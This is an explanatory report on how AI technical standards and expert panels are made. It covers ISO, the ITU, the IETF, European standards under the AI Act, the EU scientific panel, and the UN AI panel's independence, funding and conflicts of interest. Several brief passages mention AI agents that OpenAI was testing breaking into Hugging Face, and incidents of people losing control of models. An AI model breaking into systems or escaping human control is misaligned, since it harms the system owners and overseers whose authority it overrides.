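Governments can give technical advice legal force without a treaty on inspections. A technical standard begins as a recommendation that anyone may ignore, but customers can write it into contracts, legislators can refer to it in laws, and trade judges can assess a country's rules against it. In the European Union, one AI standard has had legal effect since October 2026.

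### How ISO and the IEC write an AI standard

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some of these bodies are private and others are part of a government.

An ISO project starts when two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve a proposal and at least five promise to supply experts. The experts write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it until the committee reaches consensus. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so it doesn't require everyone to agree.

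The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons aren't counted. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against. The draft meets the first condition but fails the second, since a third of the votes are against it. It could pass only if at least ten other countries, which may also vote at this stage, supported it.

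If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, the members vote again on a final draft. ISO and the IEC then publish the standard and sell copies. The process often takes about three years.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibilities. ISO cannot make anyone follow it, but an auditor can certify a company that does, and customers can refuse to buy from a company without a certificate.

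### States at the ITU, individuals at the IETF

At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, states have the final say. The agency has 193 member states and about 900 other members, including companies and universities. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023) explain in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* that these other members have formal rights to take part, and that much of the work starts in study groups where they sit alongside governments. Under a fast procedure, a draft can pass if nobody raises a substantial objection during a short comment period. Standards with policy or regulatory implications go through a slower procedure, in which the ITU consults all member states and any state at the deciding meeting can block approval.

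The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the protocols that computers use to exchange data online, has no member states. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants speak for themselves, although many work for large companies. The chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. A group can reach it without satisfying every objector, as long as it has properly considered every objection. According to the IETF's guide, five people could prevail over a hundred if the hundred had no argument that the group hadn't already answered. Nobody has to adopt an IETF protocol, but a device can't communicate with others if it doesn't use the same protocols.

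### China's proposals at the ITU

In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telecoms companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study a "New IP" that would replace the protocols carrying internet traffic. Huawei argued that existing protocols did not suit new digital applications. Britain, the EU and its member states saw no evidence of this and wanted the work to stay in bodies such as the IETF. They also feared that the internet would split into networks under local control.

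About 100 Chinese participants attended a study group meeting on the proposal in December 2020, and Burundi supported the proposal on behalf of ten African countries. The EU's members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it. At its next plenary, the study group found no consensus and ended the discussion.

The other dispute was about a standard China Telecom proposed for facial recognition in video surveillance, with applications from recording employees' attendance to tracking people's movements. The draft contained no privacy safeguards. China wanted to use the fast approval procedure, but the European Commission argued that the draft had policy implications and should go through the slow one. In December 2020, at a meeting chaired by a China Telecom employee, 20 EU countries and several allies refused to accept the standard.

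Both sides cared about these drafts because many developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy, partly because they lack the resources to write their own. Chinese companies sell surveillance equipment in many of these countries, so a standard that fitted their products would have helped them win business. Western governments also had influence to protect. As Delimatsis and colleagues point out, these governments have long used standards bodies to spread their norms, and Western companies participate heavily in the IETF.

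The objection to the facial recognition standard was strong because the EU could not have applied the standard under its own privacy law. The argument that the IETF should handle New IP was less neutral because, although the IETF maintains the existing protocols, Western companies also have more influence there.

### What trade law adds

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules. It may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. If its rules follow the standard and serve such an aim, trade judges presume that they are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country can therefore face pressure to follow a standard it voted against, although it remains free not to regulate at all.

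The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to rules about AI in a medical scanner or a toy. Rules about an online chatbot would probably fall under the separate agreement on services, which gives standards less weight.

### The beef hormone dispute

Food safety provides an example of how an expert committee's recommendation can lead to trade sanctions. Since 1989 the EU has banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1987 an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies had reviewed five of these hormones. For one of them, zeranol, the committee took a daily dose that had no hormonal effect on monkeys, 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and divided it by 100 as a safety margin. This gave an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram, or 30 micrograms for a 60 kg person.

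The committee recommended limits of 2 micrograms of zeranol per kilogram of beef muscle and 10 per kilogram of liver. Someone who ate 300 grams of muscle and 100 grams of liver at those limits would take in:

(0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.6 micrograms

This is about 5% of the acceptable daily amount.

The scientists could only recommend these limits. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments agree on food standards, declined to adopt standards for the hormones in 1991. In July 1995 it adopted them by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

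Codex standards gained legal weight in January 1995, when the WTO's food safety agreement, which names Codex as a source of international standards, took effect. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on meat from hormone-treated cattle in 1996 and won. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country may choose stricter protection than Codex standards provide if a risk assessment supports it. The EU's studies suggested that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not assess the residues in meat from treated cattle.

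The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO authorised annual trade sanctions of $116.8 million by the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars by Canada, and the United States put 100% tariffs on European goods such as Roquefort cheese. The dispute eased after 2009, when the EU agreed to let in more beef from untreated cattle. The expert committee's findings had helped to make the ban expensive. The EU could afford to keep it, but a poorer country might have had to lift the ban.

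Votes at Codex also became more contentious once they could affect trade. In 2012, Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, another growth promoter, by 69 votes to 67.

### European standards for AI

European product laws often set general safety requirements and leave the details to "harmonised standards". The European Commission requests these from European standards organisations and checks the results. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that its product meets those requirements.

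Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. High-risk systems include many of those used in education, employment and critical infrastructure. The committee missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August.

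Part of the problem was that the task was new. The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith pointed out that the EU was asking an unusually large and diverse committee for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The European Commission had also ruled out using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. In February 2026, it told the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. If another country complained that the EU was ignoring an international standard, the EU would probably need an argument like this to show that the standard was inappropriate.

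In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up standards development. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. The committee would then address any consultation comments in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but a civil society group that spots a flaw during the consultation may have to wait for that version while companies rely on the flawed text.

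In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the standards were late. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators had made the law depend so heavily on the committee's work that they had to wait for it, even though the committee had no power to suspend legislation.

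The first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286, sets out what a quality management system should contain. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. The other standards were still in development that month.

EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it and still make an inaccurate product. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process more than results, which makes it harder to enforce a particular result.

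There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, which include the most capable models, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

The European Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It has since proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

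### The AI Act's scientific panel

The EU has a more direct way to act on expert advice about general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office, its regulator for such models. They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least 80% of them must come from the EU and nearby partner countries such as Norway, with no more than three from any country.

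According to the European Commission's list, ten of the 60 members come from outside those countries, including two Americans and one person from China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also a member and so advises the European regulator.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model meets the Act's criteria for "systemic risk", which would give its developer extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide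 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An alert from the EU panel does not oblige the AI Office to act, and it does not oblige the developer to do anything until the AI Office acts. The panel is still more closely connected to legal power than the UN Panel, because it can also ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer, which the UN Panel cannot do.

At its meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel discussed incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and the possibility of AI improving itself. The European Commission's account of the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions this meeting but no qualified alert. It is too early to tell whether the experts are reluctant to issue an alert or have not yet found a case that calls for one.

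An alert would be easier to defend if there were agreed standards for the tests behind it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a group of independent researchers, possibly within the panel, write and update such standards. It also warns that rigid standards could hold back better testing methods. The group could start from the International Network's voluntary guide, which would gain legal weight if the AI Office judged developers' tests against it.

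### Do companies control the committees?

*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they worked on JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Four were current Microsoft employees.

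The European Commission accepted in January 2025 that industry supplied most of the participants. In February 2026 it cited a survey of the committee's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The gap is smaller than it appears, because 45% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified did not work for companies or consultancies. The survey may also have counted some self-employed consultants as independent.

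Neither count is reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory searched mainly on LinkedIn, where consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their work. The survey depended on who replied. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, and even the European Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

The number of seats is also a poor measure of influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. Small organisations struggle to keep up with this work. The EU gives the European trade union body an average of €366,000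 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

These accounts show how companies could dominate the committee, but not that they got the text they wanted. Hallensleben said that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, but the European Commission rejected the existing international standard on quality management. A small business association also leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. It would be better to compare successive drafts and trace who proposed each change, but the public cannot see the minutes or any working drafts before the one released for consultation.

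The European Commission's main reply is that this work requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is convincing for questions such as how to record a system's actions or protect it from hackers. It is much weaker when a standard must set how much bias is acceptable in a program that screens job applicants. An engineer can measure the bias and estimate the cost of reducing it, but this knowledge gives the engineer no special authority to decide how much bias applicants should have to accept.

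Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see who settles such questions. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that working drafts and minutes are different, since a standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, notes that the court did not decide that question. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

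Codex separates technical work from political decisions more clearly. Manufacturers supply much of the safety data, independent scientists assess it, and governments vote on the limit. The EU could similarly let companies advise on what a test can detect while public officials decide how much error or bias the law will tolerate. The European Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements, so officials would have to set those tolerances in the law or in the original request for the standard.

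## How is an expert body kept independent?

An expert body is independent if its members reach their findings without direction from governments, companies, funders or their own secretariat (the permanent staff who organise the work and raise money for it). Independent experts can still have opinions, and can still want to avoid displeasing their employers or governments. The table lists six points at which someone could use such ties to change a body's findings.

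| Point of influence | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Open applications and fixed terms, with removal only for stated reasons | Governments feel less ownership, and a bad appointment lasts for years |
| Pay | A common fund that no single donor controls | Donors may give less if they get less credit |
| Secretariat | Staff who answer only to the experts | A separate office costs more and has weaker links to the officials who will use the findings |
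| Agenda | Published criteria for choosing subjects | Choices take longer, and governments may not get answers to their own questions |
| Evidence | Labels showing who produced and paid for each piece of evidence | The work takes time, and outside checks may not exist for the newest systems |
| Final say over the text | The experts decide, and publish their disagreements | Governments can more easily disown the findings |

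The safeguards can work against one another. A rule that nobody can remove a member protects members from angry governments, but it also prevents colleagues from removing a member who they discover has hidden a consultancy. The UN Panel's final text is strongly protected, but the Panel has much weaker protection from the influence of its funders, its secretariat and its members' own interests.

### Appointment and removal

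The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates for the UN Panel, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The US delegate still complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had made its choice, the Philippine outlet Inquirer reports. The selection criteria of expertise, discipline, geography and gender were public, but they could justify many different lists of 40 people.

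Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine had a narrower complaint, about a possible conflict of interest involving someone Russia had nominated. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an expert's judgement.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and the Panel reports that each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member can cite this promise when refusing an instruction. But outsiders cannot tell whether a member has quietly followed one, and the promise gives little protection to a scientist whose government also controls the university that employs them.

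The UN General Assembly did not set out how to remove a member of the panel, or when a member must stand aside from a decision. It appointed all 40 members for the same three years, so governments that disliked the panel's reports could replace everyone at once in 2029. Staggered terms would make that harder. The Assembly also left open whether members can serve twice. If they can, those who want a second term have a reason not to offend the governments that vote on reappointment. A single, longer term would remove that reason, but the panel would lose its most experienced members when their terms ended.

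### Who pays?

Panel members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The UN therefore cannot use pay to pressure them, but their employers can. In June 2026 Bengio told the General Assembly that most members had two or three panel meetings a week, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A large technology company can spare a researcher for these meetings more easily than a small university can.

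The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate. The panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by the founder of eBay. It does not state how much each donor gave, or how the donations were split between money and help in kind.

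Bengio also told the Assembly that a meeting in Madrid in April had been vital to finishing the report on time, and asked governments to pay for more such meetings. A scientist who briefs governments on his findings and asks them for money in the same speech is in an awkward position, even if nobody attaches conditions. A donor can also do harm by withdrawing, as nearly happened to the CVE catalogue in 2025. Donors can also influence which questions experts study. Microsoft, for example, helped to pay for RAND's study of an attribution body after calling for such a body itself.

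Diplomats tightened the rules during negotiations. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests and did not require donations to be public. The final resolution requires both. However, it drops the draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, so a member could now argue that the rule doesn't cover a tie that only appears to be a conflict.

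### The secretariat that states did not want

Oweke, the former negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. He describes agencies that fight over mandates and shrinking donations, lobby governments, and interpret the rules to suit themselves. States wanted the UN to handle the panel's administration and logistics but stay out of its working methods and the content of its reports.

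The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with members from ITU and UNESCO. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the coordinator, and its staff also handle fundraising and publicity. The panel states in its published answers that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

The panel's staffing arrangements partly support its independence. Three people from the United Nations University helped write and edit the July report. They answered to the panel on matters of substance but had to share what they wrote with the rest of the secretariat. Another nine people from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs, including three from UNESCO. UNESCO promotes its own Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and the panel assesses whether instruments of that kind work.

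None of this shows that UN staff changed a finding. But unpaid members with three months to write a report must have relied heavily on people who were paid to help, and whoever writes the first draft has some influence over the final one. If the panel hired its own staff, it would depend less on the UN but need more money from donors.

### Agenda, evidence and the final text

Bengio told the Assembly that the members chose the panel's seven subjects together and then ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Every member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to settle urgent questions. The process was open to the 40 members, but outsiders cannot see why one subject got more space than another.

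At the same meeting the EU suggested nine subjects for the panel's thematic briefs, including children, labour markets and cyber security. The panel began instead with the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this case, and why it treated it as a problem with AI agents rather than as an ordinary failure of secure design and corporate oversight.

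The panel's choice of incident is easy to explain, since it was recent and serious. The question of how the panel framed it is harder to dismiss, because the framing affects the remedy. A government may pay for technical research if it sees a problem of control, or change its liability law if it sees negligence. The panel discussed liability in the brief and traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. But it has not published criteria for choosing or framing its subjects, so readers can't tell whether it considered the alternatives.

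*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an earlier article by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point about evidence. The panel warned in July that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, but then relied heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them without explaining how it had corrected for this. If the panel left those figures out, it would have little to say about the newest models, which outsiders rarely get to test. It could at least state next to each figure who produced it and who paid for it.

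Nobody outside the panel has to approve the final text of its reports, so any pressure on the wording has to come through the members themselves. Tucker and colleagues were therefore too suspicious when they wrote that it was unclear whether governments filter the reports. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that the members had felt pulled by governments and by a field that industry largely funds, but had resisted. Outsiders can't check this without records of the discussions.

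### Five recommendations

Tucker and Dignum work at Umeå University in Sweden, as do their co-authors. They wrote in July that the missing information was "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. Their complaint was that the panel asked the public to trust it without showing how it protected its independence. They made five recommendations, the first three for the panel and the other two for governments and the UN Secretariat:

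1. Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including what counts as consensus.
2. Publish summaries of meetings, records of deliberation, submissions of evidence and replies to expert comments.
3. Present competing scientific views where members disagree, and state how strong the evidence is for each.
4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's contribution and conditions, and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal, which means standing aside from a decision.
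5. Pay for the panel from pooled or ring-fenced money, and separate its scientific work from the secretariat.

The first and third would require little besides time. The second could make members less candid, especially those from countries that punish dissent. The IPCC strikes a reasonable compromise by publishing the comments on its drafts and the authors' replies, but not the authors' private discussions. The fifth is the hardest to achieve because donors must be willing to give up control over how the panel uses their money.

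The fourth would make the most difference, but somebody has to write the rules. Member governments set the conflict-of-interest policies of the IPCC and IPBES. Oweke points out that the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own procedures, because governments could not agree on any. They will therefore write the panel's first conflict-of-interest policy and also be bound by it. They could reduce this problem by putting some outsiders on the committee that applies the policy.

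Tucker and colleagues disclosed interests of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors. Readers can judge how much these interests matter, and they could do the same for the panel's members if the UN published the members' declarations.

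### Documented ties and inferred influence

Oweke counts four panel members, or one in ten, whose main job is at a large American technology company. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one of them, Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind. The count leaves out shares, grants and consultancies, as well as jobs at companies in other countries. In June the EU asked the co-chairs how the panel managed such conflicts in practice. It also wanted safeguards to keep members' employers out of the panel's internal deliberations.

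In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose systems it assesses. By his account, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is a limited admission, because the General Assembly had already assumed that members would have conflicts when it told them to disclose any. Before the investigation, the UN had published its general position that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial.

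Some ties of this kind have been public for years. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio helps lead, started in 2025 with money from funders including the investor Jaan Tallinn and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

These facts show that a co-chair's organisation has shared funders with two AI companies, but not that any funder influenced the panel's reports. It also isn't clear which way any influence would run. An investor in Anthropic might gain from a report that played down the dangers of AI, but these funders also pay for research on catastrophic risks and might prefer a report that stressed them. To show influence, an investigator would need something like a donor's comments on a draft and a change that followed, or a series of findings that favoured the donors'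 views over the evidence.

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced the same kind of accusation after the 2009 flu pandemic. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO was also keeping secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic. In 2011 an outside review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it concluded that the secrecy had fed the suspicion.

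### How other bodies handle members' interests

Tucker and colleagues compare three systems for handling experts' conflicts of interest. The most open is that of the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU and publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The agency also limits what people with conflicts can do. For example, a drug company employee cannot join its committees but can sometimes answer questions as a witness and then leave before the experts reach a conclusion.

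Ties to an applicant's rivals can also compromise an expert's independence. In March 2024 the EU's highest court annulled a refusal to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because one of the experts the European Medicines Agency consulted was working on a competing product. The applicant did not have to prove that this expert had influenced anyone.

The WHO asks experts to declare their interests before each meeting. Its staff then decide whether each expert can take part fully, partly or not at all, and the WHO discloses relevant interests at the meeting and in the report. This process suits groups that meet for a few days on one subject. It would suit the UN Panel less well, because its members serve for three years and cover subjects from farming to cyber security.

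The IPCC keeps its authors' conflict-of-interest declarations confidential, and a standing committee deals with difficult cases. It had no policy on such conflicts until critics attacked it in 2010, after its error about Himalayan glaciers. Newspapers also accused its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from his advice to companies. Accountants from KPMG found that the fees had gone to the research institute he ran and not to him, but the IPCC had no rules to point to in his defence.

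The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy covering the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff. Governments adopted a policy in May 2011 and the detailed procedures that November. The IPCC can keep an author whose conflict can't be resolved if the author's contribution is unique and the risk is manageable, but it must make the conflict public.

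The IPCC's policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. A scientist who holds a strong opinion but has nothing personal to gain from it does not have a conflict. The IPCC deals with opinions by choosing author teams with a range of views. This distinction would help the UN Panel. Bengio's colleagues can balance his opinion that advanced AI is dangerous, but he should declare his post at LawZero because it is a professional interest.

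A case from the same month as the IPCC's new policy shows why posts at non-profits count. The IPCC announced that renewable sources could meet close to 80% of the world's energy needs by mid-century. The figure came from the most optimistic of 164 scenarios, and a Greenpeace employee had helped write both that scenario and the IPCC chapter that assessed it.

Members of the UN Panel disclose their interests when they apply and whenever those interests change, but the panel published none of the declarations with its July report. Tucker and colleagues want it to follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations. That seems right, because even the IPCC, which keeps its forms confidential, has a committee to examine them. The EU's AI Act already requires the experts on its scientific panel to make their declarations public. Bengio sits on both panels, so he has to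 publish his interests for the EU but not for the UN.

### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. The average suggestion was about $16 when the researchers paid advisers for accurate guesses, and about $20 when they secretly paid advisers for high guesses. It rose to about $24 when the volunteers knew that advisers were paid for high guesses.

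The volunteers discounted the advice once they knew, but not enough, and their guesses rose from about $17 to about $18. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had warned the volunteers, or they may have exaggerated to offset the distrust they expected.

The advisers in this experiment could not refuse the payments. In a 2014 study, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers reject conflicts of interest, and many did so when they would otherwise have to disclose them. Public declarations might therefore work best on people who have not yet accepted a consultancy or bought shares. Neither experiment closely resembles the UN Panel, whose 40 scientists write together, can correct one another and have reputations to lose.

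Evidence about real experts comes mainly from medicine. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 reviews that found no harm. The case is extreme, but it is worrying for the UN Panel because those authors, like the Panel, were summarising published research and had much the same studies to choose from as everyone else.

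The effect on committees looks smaller. In 2020 Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues combined studies of medical advisory committees and found that favourable recommendations were about 1.2 times as common where there were financial conflicts, though the margin of error just included no difference.

Recusal is stronger than disclosure, but researchers know less about its effects. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. They found that 28% of participants had declared a conflict of interest and only 1% had recused themselves. If everyone with a conflict had been recused, the votes would often have been less favourable to the drug under review, but the majority decision would not have changed at any meeting.

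Genevieve Pham-Kanter later studied 15 years of votes on these committees. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker voted for the drug 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members who also had ties to the maker's competitors were no more likely to vote for it than members without ties.

These findings don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because conflicts of interest aren't assigned at random. A doctor may agree to advise a company because she already thinks well of its drug. Still, Pham-Kanter's result suggests that a full-time job at one company is more of a concern than small grants from several.

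### Would a ban on industry ties go too far?

The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups, wanted the UN to keep industry-backed people off the panel and to consult companies only on clear terms, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The objection is that the panel would lose people it needs, because private firms build most of the leading AI models and scientists who have never worked at one may misunderstand how these firms train and test their systems.

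A ban on everyone with industry funding would also exclude many academics. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

The objection is weaker if the ban covers only current employees. The EU filled its scientific panel even though the AI Act requires the experts to be independent of AI developers. The UN Panel needs members with inside knowledge of the companies more than the EU's panel does, because it cannot get information through a regulator. But current employees usually cannot share their employer's secrets, and people who have left the industry also have general experience of building large models.

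Before the UN settled the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise. Companies would have a separate advisory council, and each working group could include no more than three experts with industry ties. That cap would be a weak limit in the current panel, which has 40 members and seven groups. If each member joins only one group, the average group has fewer than six people, and three would be about half of it.

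The panel could instead treat members who work for AI companies as witnesses, following the European Medicines Agency. These members would explain how firms build and test models, and answer other members' questions, but would not draft or approve passages about their employers' products. The rule would also have to cover competitors' products. When the panel assessed the incident at OpenAI, for example, a Google employee had an interest in how harshly it judged OpenAI.

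The panel would lose little expertise if these four of its 40 members stood aside from the relevant passages. It would be somewhat less open, though, because members should not read drafts of passages from which they have stood aside.

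## Why do governments accept or ignore an expert body's findings?

A government can trust an expert body's independence and still ignore its findings. It may think the body has no right to study the subject, as the United States argued about the UN Panel in February 2026. Or it may believe the findings but decide acting on them would cost too much. The record of the ozone treaty, whose expert panels have probably influenced governments more than most such panels have, suggests cost is usually the bigger obstacle.

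### What makes a body legitimate?

Legitimacy is not the same as fair procedure, broad representation or useful results. The Codex food commission followed its own rules when it adopted limits for hormones in beef, but the EU kept its ban. The UN Panel has members from all five of the UN's regional groups, but the United States rejects it. Defenders around the world use the CVE catalogue of software flaws because it works, even though it depends on money from one American agency.

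Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate the question of whether people believe an institution has the right to rule from the question of whether it really does. Their standard addresses the second question. They think the consent of states is not enough, since many governments do not represent their people, and that global democracy is too much to ask. An institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states, and they judge it on three further points:

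- It must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and liberty.
- It must provide benefits that people could not get without it. Its claim is weaker if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching would not cost too much.
- Its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq failed this test, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

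An institution can meet these standards to different degrees, and it can sometimes fall short on one and still deserve support. Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to give outsiders the information needed to judge the institutions and challenge their goals.

The standard was meant for bodies that make rules, such as the World Trade Organization, so an advisory panel should face a less demanding one. The UN Panel easily meets the human rights criterion. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it also offers a broad assessment whose writers every UN member can question. It is weakest on openness because it did not publish its members' declared interests with its July report.

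Buchanan and Keohane also argue that people have reasons to respect a legitimate institution's rules even when they dislike a particular one. The equivalent for an expert body is that governments take its findings seriously even when those findings are unwelcome. The Geneva Dialogue in July was a poor test of this because governments mostly endorsed findings that suited them.

### What raises public support?

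Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested which qualities of these organisations ordinary people care about. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most participants read a favourable statement about an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group rated their confidence without reading a statement. All participants gave separate ratings for the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

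| What the statement described | Average rise in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
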